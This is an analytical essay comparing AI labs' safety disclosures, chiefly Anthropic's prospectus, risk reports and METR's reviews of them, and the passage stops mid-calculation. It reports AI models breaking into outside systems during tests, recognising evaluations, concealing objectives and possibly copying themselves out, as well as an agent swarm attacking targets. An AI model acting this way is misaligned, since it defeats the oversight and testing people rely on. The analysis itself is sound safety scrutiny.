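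| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Overall score out of 4.3, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

SaferAI and the institute rank the companies in nearly the same order, but the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The institute's reviewers considered much more than the frameworks, while SaferAI gave Meta points for describing specific ways a catastrophe could happen. The institute gives its scores to two decimal places, which is more precision than seven people's judgements can support.

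Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* names the four companies that did not answer the survey: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They also received the four lowest scores. Companies that don't answer surveys may well do less about safety, but reviewers could also give them little credit for work they can't see. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI.

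According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Competition could explain this, but so could legal caution. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives a lab a reason to withdraw a promise it doubts it will keep.

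### Truth and motive

A document can score badly even though its conclusion is true. AI Lab Watch describes a case in which Meta concluded from its tests that a model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion was still correct, but its tests had given it no good reason to be sure. Nobody could have learned either fact by scoring Meta's report. Learning them takes new tests or access to the company's evidence. The evaluation group METR has had such access for some of its reviews.

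It is even harder to tell from a document who asked for its wording. If a threshold is vague, a lawyer might have insisted on that to avoid a fine, an executive might have wanted the freedom to release a model, or the scientists might not have known where to set it.

Researchers can learn more by following documents over time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe earlier studies in which companies wrote more about cybersecurity risks after the SEC issued guidance on them, although researchers disagree about whether the quality of these disclosures improved. The regulator's demand appears to have led companies to write more warnings, not more confident claims.

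Someone could run a similar test on AI labs by comparing their system cards before and after California's law took effect in January 2026. Suppose the share of safety verdicts that came with a stated uncertainty fell from 40% to 25% at labs the law covers, and from 40% to 35% at labs it doesn't. The extra fall of ten percentage points would be the law's apparent effect. But there are so few labs that one company changing its template could produce a difference of that size.

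## What the same company tells investors, the public and its staff

Labs differ in how confident they are, how dangerous their models are and how careful their lawyers are, and a comparison between labs can't easily separate these. Comparing what one company tells different audiences removes some of those differences. Anthropic is the best case, because its staff, its chief executive and its lawyers all wrote about the same dangers between September and November 2026. The company sounded no surer in its prospectus than its staff did that it had the danger under control, but it was vaguer about how likely a catastrophe was. An investor who read only the prospectus would also have got a different idea of how willing Anthropic was to slow down.

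### What people at Anthropic said that autumn

Employees of the leading AI companies had already made their unease public in July, when they signed an open statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatures saved on July 28 (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Some of them may just value their privacy, but since nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, the opinions that employees give under their own names may be milder than those of the staff as a whole.

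Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his claims that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operated under, but not fake. He also said that researchers who could see the hazards kept working because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

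Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied the next day, while still employed there, that "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

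A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The other was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets. He proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access, but not to slowing down alone.

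The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reports that Reuters reviewed a draft of the prospectus in late September. Anthropic filed the public version on October 26. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation to carry out his plan.

| Question | Prospectus | Chief executive's essays | Coxon and Hubinger |
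|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | Hubinger: ">10% within the next decade" for human extinction |
| Does a solution exist? | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | "I believe it is possible to build AI safely" | Hubinger: "we do not yet have a plan" for superintelligence |
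| Will the company slow down? | Constant releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (September draft) | "We must slow the pace", but a pause is "infeasible and undesirable" | Coxon: both labs are "racing" |
| What does competition do? | Anthropic will lose to rivals unless its AI improves itself, in Mowshowitz's summary | It can drive a "race to the bottom", or a race to the top | Coxon: researchers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster |

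### Probabilities and dates

The answers in the first row concern different events, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Hubinger gave a personal estimate of the chance of human extinction within ten years. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus also covers catastrophes that most people would survive, and it is conditional. In the fuller version that Ortutay quotes, the risk comes from advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponize it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

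An investor can do more with Hubinger's figure. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means a yearly chance of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1%. No calculation of this kind is possible with "could pose".

Amodei objects to such figures in his November essay. He thinks it is wrong to imagine AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is true, but a forecaster can still guess what they will do, and Amodei seems to have done so in his own earlier estimate of 10% to 25%. His claim that the right choices would make the risks very small doesn't contradict that range. Suppose the right choices would cut the risk to 0.5%, the wrong ones would leave it at 30%, and there is a two-in-three chance that people choose well. The overall risk is then

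(2/3 × 0.5%) + (1/3 × 30%) ≈ 10.3%.

A reader who remembers only "very small" will come away far more reassured than Amodei's own estimate justifies.

The essays also give a timeframe for a risk that the prospectus leaves undated. Amodei worried that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, assuming the agents were more capable than OpenAI's and about as badly misaligned. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Mills reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Without a date, that warning can never be publicly proved wrong. Legal caution is a good explanation for the missing date, because the safe harbour for predictions does not cover initial public offerings.

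Amodei published his dated warning about six weeks before the public filing, so the limits on what a company may say outside its prospectus don't seem to have silenced him. At Anthropic, the law may have influenced which document contained the specific claims more than whether anyone made them.

Anthropic also gave the public information about safety spending that its draft for investors left out. In September, it announced that safety work had received about 6% of its research computing power during one sample week in July. In the draft, according to The Straits Times, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and admitted that the returns on it were unclear, but did not disclose how much it spent. The 6% figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, so it doesn't show the full safety budget, but it is more than Reuters found in the draft.

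### Slowing down

Anthropic's statements to different audiences differ most on recursive self-improvement. Amodei told the public in September that it could outrun people's ability to control AI and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the same process, under the name "closing the loop", was Anthropic's core business plan. By his account, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this process.

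Anthropic could defend both statements. It may want a rule that stops every lab and still plan to keep racing until there is one. Amodei writes in his essay that limits on the pace require coordination across the industry, and Mowshowitz found the same condition in the prospectus. In November Amodei asked for speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which would also restrict Anthropic. Both audiences were therefore hearing about the same conditional policy, but the public heard mainly about what Anthropic would like to happen, while investors heard mainly about what it would do in the meantime.

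The company's behaviour in September fits what it told investors. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. The release didn't break a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing meant taking adequate time to make models safe, not halting technical progress. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic took adequate time over the model, and the essay set no minimum.

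Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. But in the November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic presented itself as more willing to make sacrifices when addressing the public than when addressing investors, who would share the cost. This is the best evidence in the Anthropic case that an audience's wishes shaped what the company wrote. However, the reassurance was about profits, and Anthropic gave it without claiming that its models were safe.

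Investors could also see from the cover of Anthropic's prospectus that the company might not maximize profit. The cover describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". It does not specify how much profit the company would give up.

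### Two readings of the prospectus

Mills called Anthropic's prospectus "an unusually candid warning". In it, the company disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though it said it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. It also warned that its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Nolan quotes another warning, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

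The most important admissions in the risk factors concern the evidence for safety. Anthropic wrote in the September draft that its models may recognise when they are being tested, and called this a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop abilities that nobody discovers until after release. In the October version it warned that models had become better at concealing their objectives. These statements cast doubt on the reassuring verdicts in the company's system cards, because a model that recognises a test can behave well only during the test.

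Mowshowitz argues for the opposite reading, because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. The extinction warning supports his view. In it, Anthropic refers to advanced AI systems in general and doesn't say who might build them badly or allow them too much autonomy. The company is more direct about lesser harms, writing in the draft that "our development of highly advanced models" could increase the risk that "our models cause harm".

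Anthropic also acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". Investors could not have learned from that phrase that the head of alignment science put the chance of extinction above 10% and thought the company had no plan for superintelligence. He had already published both opinions, but investors would have had to look for them elsewhere.

The phrase also raises the possibility that the posts by Coxon and Hubinger forced the company to warn investors about existential risk. Once a senior employee has said publicly that AI could kill everyone, leaving the subject out of a prospectus becomes legally risky. The September draft contained the warning, but Reuters saw that draft almost three weeks after the posts. Anthropic had first filed confidentially in June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. SEC rules normally require a company to make its confidential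 drafts public before it starts marketing the shares, so outsiders should be able to check the June draft. If it has the same warning, the posts did not cause it.

The length of the risk factors is weak evidence for either side. The 69,800 words also cover computing contracts, opposition to data centres, a few very large customers and a dispute with the Pentagon, and Mowshowitz considers most prospectuses repetitive boilerplate. But it is hard to argue that Anthropic buried its worst warning among these topics, because newspapers put it in their headlines within a day.

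Chakravorti wants AI companies to write a second kind of prospectus, about the risks to the public. Anthropic's warnings to investors show why he might want one. When it described a serious accident involving another company's AI, for example, it listed damage to the industry's reputation, a public backlash and new regulation that could hurt its business. This narrow view of harm is not a sign of bad faith, because a prospectus for investors is supposed to cover risks to the business.

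Both readings are partly right. Anthropic openly described how its safety measures and tests could fail but said little about how likely they were to fail, as one would expect from legal caution.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think Anthropic's warnings sell its products and shares. Quartz made a mild version of this charge, saying that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 also read as a "positioning statement". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the September essay's call to slow down came from the company winning the race. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect its lead. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still did not want him to have so much power over the outcome.

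Anthropic's statements support part of the charge. Ortutay notes that the company stresses safety to attract business customers, and it told investors that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. Amodei said in November that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He wants those companies to copy the practice, but his account also shows that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire people.

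The simplest reply to the claim that Amodei stirs up fear to protect his market position is that he means what he writes. The newsletter writer saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, answered the claim with "I don't buy it" and praised his intellectual honesty. This is weak evidence, because a skilled marketer would try to make the same impression. A warning is better evidence of sincerity when it costs the speaker money. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. People rarely give up money like that for a former employer's publicity, but Coxon's decision is not evidence of Amodei's motives.

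Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, well before he helped found Anthropic, so he did not invent his concern for a share sale. He could still have chosen when and how to express it with the sale in mind. The timing of his September essay is hard to interpret because a critic could link it to any of three events: it appeared within a week of Coxon's resignation, ten days before a new model and six weeks before the public filing.

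The State of AI, a little-known website, argued before the filing that existential risk had been an easy subject for Anthropic for five years, because warnings set it apart from its rivals. On this view, a document signed by the directors and filed with the SEC would be a more serious test. Signing does make false reassurance legally risky, but warnings protect the company from lawsuits. Anthropic's existential warning is therefore poor evidence that the company is sincere. Its admissions about hidden objectives and unreliable tests are somewhat better evidence, since they weaken its claim to be the safe choice for customers, but its lawyers would have wanted those included too.

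If Anthropic's warnings were only marketing, its staff would emphasize dangers that make its models look powerful and avoid those that make the company look unprepared. Amodei's essays fit this pattern, because he describes great danger but is confident that careful developers can handle it. Hubinger's post does not fit, because a company concerned only with marketing would not want a senior employee to announce that it has no plan for the central problem. The two men may differ because of their jobs, or Amodei may be more optimistic. Anthropic could also profit from warnings it believes, so evidence that it gains from them does not show that they are insincere.

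### What the share price cannot show

Anthropic sold its shares in November at a price above the range it had given investors. That price is not evidence that investors were unconcerned by the warnings, or that they rewarded the company for its honesty.

One problem is that Anthropic and its banks chose the price range after the risk factors were public, since the version of the prospectus filed on October 26 left the range blank. The range could therefore already have allowed for any harm the warnings did. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors would have paid $110 a share without the warnings and $100 with them. If the banks set a cautious range of $80 to $90, the shares could sell for $95, above the range, even though the warnings had reduced what investors would pay by $10. Measuring the value of candour would require a comparison with an otherwise identical company that had given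 no warnings.

Investors also had many other things to consider, including quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, as Mowshowitz reports. The effect of a few paragraphs about extinction would be hard to detect alongside those figures. The paragraphs also weren't news, since Reuters had reported the main warning a month before the public filing and Amodei had been giving his own odds for much longer.

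Extinction is also a strange risk to put a price on. Imagine a share that pays $10 a year forever, bought by someone who wants a return of 8%. It is worth $125. If there is a 1.05% chance each year that humanity ends and the payments stop, the value falls to

10 × 0.9895 / (0.08 + 0.0105) ≈ $109.

But the same chance would reduce the value of shares in a supermarket, so it gives investors no reason to prefer the supermarket to Anthropic. Even if they believed the warning, they might sensibly ignore that possibility when choosing between companies. A smaller disaster, such as an accident that killed thousands of people and led to lawsuits beyond what any insurer could pay, might ruin Anthropic but leave the supermarket unharmed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that investors face an unusual challenge in weighing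 the promise of the technology against its dangers. They would need to know how much of the danger comes from these smaller disasters, but the warning puts both kinds in one phrase.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, also described its risks to investors when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the filing's main body, or 14%, according to The Straits Times. Those pages also covered rockets and satellites. In Anthropic's September draft, risk factors took up roughly 80 of 261 pages, or 31%, nearly twice the space Anthropic used to describe its business.

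Both companies were liable under the same law for what their prospectuses omitted, so fear of lawsuits can't by itself explain why Anthropic wrote twice as much as the other company. Anthropic's staff had said more in public about extinction, so its lawyers had more to cover. Anthropic may also have wanted to write more about risk, out of conviction or for its brand. The page counts don't show which company was more honest about its models, because investors could learn more from one paragraph about a specific failure of Grok than from ten pages of generic warnings.

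Karpf notes that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. This was in September, three months after the June share sale, so the buyers could not have taken it into account. If he meant it, they now own part of a company whose chief executive is open to slowing one of its main businesses.

OpenAI can't yet provide a third comparison because it has filed only confidentially. In late October, Parekh expected it to list in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also welcomed Amodei's proposal, so investors will be able to check whether OpenAI's prospectus, once it is public, describes a slowdown as a plan, a risk to revenue or neither. Its warnings about catastrophe may be harder to interpret, because OpenAI's lawyers will be able to read Anthropic's filing. If they borrow its wording, the same sentence about existential risk could appear in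 both filings whatever the two companies privately believe.

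## Safety thresholds, risk reports and what outside reviewers found

A company can list dangers in a prospectus without deciding how serious they are, but under its safety framework it must decide whether its models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic publishes much of the reasoning behind its decisions, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, reviewed that reasoning five times between October 2025 and November 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating every time, but its objections to the evidence grew more serious. By November 2026, it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that the company had judged they had not reached.

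### How a threshold produces a yes or a no

Suppose a lab promises to add safeguards once its model gives a novice a 50% chance of completing some dangerous task. Its tests suggest 40%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 55%. Whether the lab must add the safeguards depends on the burden of proof. If it has to act only after showing that the chance has reached 50%, it can do nothing, but if it has to act unless it has shown that the chance is below 50%, it must add them.

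In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against people seeking help with biological and other weapons. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, as it had been able to for earlier models, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. That July OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached the "High" threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

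Both decisions are evidence that labs don't always overstate their certainty, because each company published a doubt and accepted a burden as a result. The burden was bearable, though, since both could still release their products. Admitting the same doubt would be a harder test of a lab's candour if it meant cancelling a release.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz writes that he takes thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He expects a lab to rewrite or work round a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it is technically below. He would prefer labs to honour a threshold even when it seems wrong, because people rushing towards a release can usually find a reason why it shouldn't count.

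The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the weapons threshold now covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. He thinks this is reasonable as the main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to the same weapons.

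### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular risk reports, which Anthropic says go beyond the analysis in its system cards, and a public plan for safety work.

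Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a company that stopped alone would let less careful rivals set the pace of development.

In October, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed the new version among Anthropic's failings, objecting that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its model Mythos. He also argued that a responsible company has far more influence on other companies if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but the same argument could justify weakening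 almost any promise that slows a company down.

The change could make Anthropic's statements more accurate. When a yes would halt a company's work, everyone who prepares the verdict has a strong reason to answer no. Under version 3 a yes is less disruptive, so Anthropic has less reason to avoid one. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer hold the company to a pause it promised in advance.

### From "very low" to "low"

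Anthropic began rating the danger from its models before version 3 required it to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of harmful actions that a model takes on its own. The report was practice for obligations the company might face later.

| Published | Models | Danger | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Harmful actions by the model itself | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
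| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Harmful actions by the model itself | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Automated research | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Harmful actions by the model itself | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Harmful actions by the model itself | Low |

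Much of the press coverage in August led with the last change, in which Anthropic raised its rating. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents, but maintained that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

A company can sensibly raise its estimate of a risk just because it trusts its own reasoning less. Suppose Anthropic's argument implies a 0.01% chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and that the chance would be 1% if it had a serious flaw. If the company is 99% sure that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

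0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.02%.

If the incidents cut that confidence to 90%, the chance becomes

0.90 × 0.01% + 0.10 × 1% ≈ 0.11%.

The risk is more than five times higher, although every step of the argument is the same. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for Anthropic's risk levels, because the company has attached no numbers to the words it uses for them. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so he expects the choice between them to be partly a matter of feel.

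METR did not always distinguish "low" from "very low" risk either, a difference that made headlines ten months after its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the executive summary, METR agrees that the risk from Opus 4 is "low", but in a later passage it agrees that the risk is "very low".

In its August chapter on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic also changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in safeguards lasted eleven months. Readers who relied on the February rating could not have known about the gap.

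Anthropic published both changes about two months after filing confidentially to sell shares. A company determined to reassure investors would have preferred to omit them, so the pressure to reassure can't have been overwhelming. But Anthropic had already disclosed three of the cybersecurity incidents in July and would have struggled to defend an unchanged rating.

### The argument for the August rating

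The August report is 186 pages long and covers Anthropic's models as of July 15. In the chapter on harmful actions by the models themselves, Anthropic tries to add up the expected catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that a well-informed person would consider unethical, illegal or contrary to what the company intended.

It first divides misalignment into three types: the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each type, the risk is the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do, multiplied by the share of that harm nobody would prevent. As an invented example, a type with a 10% chance of occurring that would kill 1,000 people, where Anthropic would prevent 90% of the deaths, adds

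0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10 expected deaths.

Anthropic describes the quantities in words instead. Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it helps much when nobody can measure its inputs. The table lists Anthropic's eight claims with his replies.

| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. | Probably true for now, but the evidence comes from tests, and a model with such abilities might hide them there. |
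| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | Reasonable if only catastrophes count. |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | He agrees, but thinks models that recognise tests weaken the evidence more than Anthropic allows. |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. | Probably true, but the case rests mostly on past experience. |
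| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment. | He is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of the company. |
| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. | He disagrees, because a company is unlikely to have dealt with something it never noticed. |
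| 7. The list of possible threats is sufficient. | He disagrees. Ruling out eight threats that Anthropic thought of doesn't rule out others. |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low. | That would be his guess too, but he doesn't find it obvious. |

Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too, so the eight claims offer less protection than eight independent reasons would. If three safeguards each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail together 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, and all three fail whenever it is, the chance of losing all three is at least 5%, which is 50 times as high.

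Claim 8 raises a simpler problem. The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so if the risk from deliberate misalignment is "low", the overall risk is at least "low". Mowshowitz points out that this makes it hard to see how the arguments could still support "very low". He would lean towards "medium".

Mowshowitz also became slightly more worried after reading the argument, because he had expected Anthropic's best case to be stronger. A reader who had expected a weaker case could reasonably have become less worried. Mowshowitz still thought better of the company for publishing the report, since it revealed alarming facts that the company could have withheld.

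Another doubt is whether training fitted the models to the tests of their behaviour, a possibility that Anthropic's own model Claude raised when Anthropic had it review the assessment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, has raised a similar doubt about the industry in general. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, cites him for the point that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has taught models to game the measures of good behaviour that companies report. If it has, a good score would be weak evidence of how a model acts when the stakes are real.

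### What METR accepted, and on what evidence

METR's first review was its most favourable. METR agreed with the October 2025 rating and found Anthropic's evidence strong enough to support it, but thought the company might be overconfident about how reliably it would detect harmful intentions. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report before readers saw it.

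In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 acting harmfully was very low but not negligible, but said several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. METR was confident partly because the public had been using the model for weeks and no major incidents or dramatic new abilities had emerged.

One half of that reassurance is stronger than the other. If Opus 4.6 had dramatic new abilities, thousands of customers would have had a reason to use them and talk about them, so their silence is evidence that it didn't. A few weeks without a major incident is much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and it covers only the incidents people know about. In January 2026 an early version of the same model broke into an outside organisation's system during a test, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until August.

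Before Mythos 5's release in June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what it could not do. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model made poor choices on an open-ended research task and the results fitted the existing trend. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

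The October review again covered harmful actions by the models themselves. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that this risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

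That last doubt is damaging because readers learn nothing from a "low" rating if the company's method would produce it whether the risk was low or high. METR had its own reason to agree with the rating, but that reason will stop holding as models improve, and METR's June tests had already failed to find the limits of Mythos 5's abilities.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's most detailed criticism concerns the February rating for automated research. By then Anthropic's models scored so high on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer help rule out danger. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software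 around it.

The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%, so even if all 16 had ticked it, their answers would have been a poor basis for "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 did not tick that box at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected the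 company to correct the text.

Correcting one of the 16 answers hardly changes the result. The bigger issue is that five of the 16 staff surveyed first gave an answer other than "unlikely", but were later covered by a sentence that began with "none". This is a case of uncertainty absorption, although Anthropic did disclose the five original answers in the model's system card.

Contacting only those five could also have biased the result. Suppose each person asked to reconsider has a 20% chance of changing their answer. On average, one of the five would switch to the reassuring answer. If Anthropic had also contacted the other 11, about two would have switched the other way, and the number of worried staff would have risen from five to about six. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and classed the problem as minor.

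The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs on whether to rule the threshold in or out. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

People are bad at judging how AI affects their work, and better wording would not have solved that problem. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff could also be far off, but not that they underrated AI, since the programmers overrated it.

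METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. AI could still speed up progress enormously if it ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR answered "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It agreed with the other four claims it assessed.

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research. The rating appears to have been right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the rating in February, and it could not have known then how those months of public use would turn out.

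### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

In the August report, Anthropic replaced some of this vagueness with numbers. Its threshold for automated research is now met when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. It describes the threshold as a potential early warning. The outcome it fears most, which would come later, is recursive self-improvement so rapid that the effective scale of the technology grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

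Anthropic also reported results from CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. The company thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, and its best model scored 62.8%. The 85% figure is useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because labs rarely state in advance what result would change their minds.

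METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Its main evidence is in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

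Those estimates don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because only the part of the increase that comes from automation counts. Suppose that part is 60%. If progress is 2 times as fast as before, automation alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 1.6 times,

which is short of a doubling. If progress is 2.8 times as fast, the figure is

1 + 0.6 × (2.8 − 1) ≈ 2.1 times,

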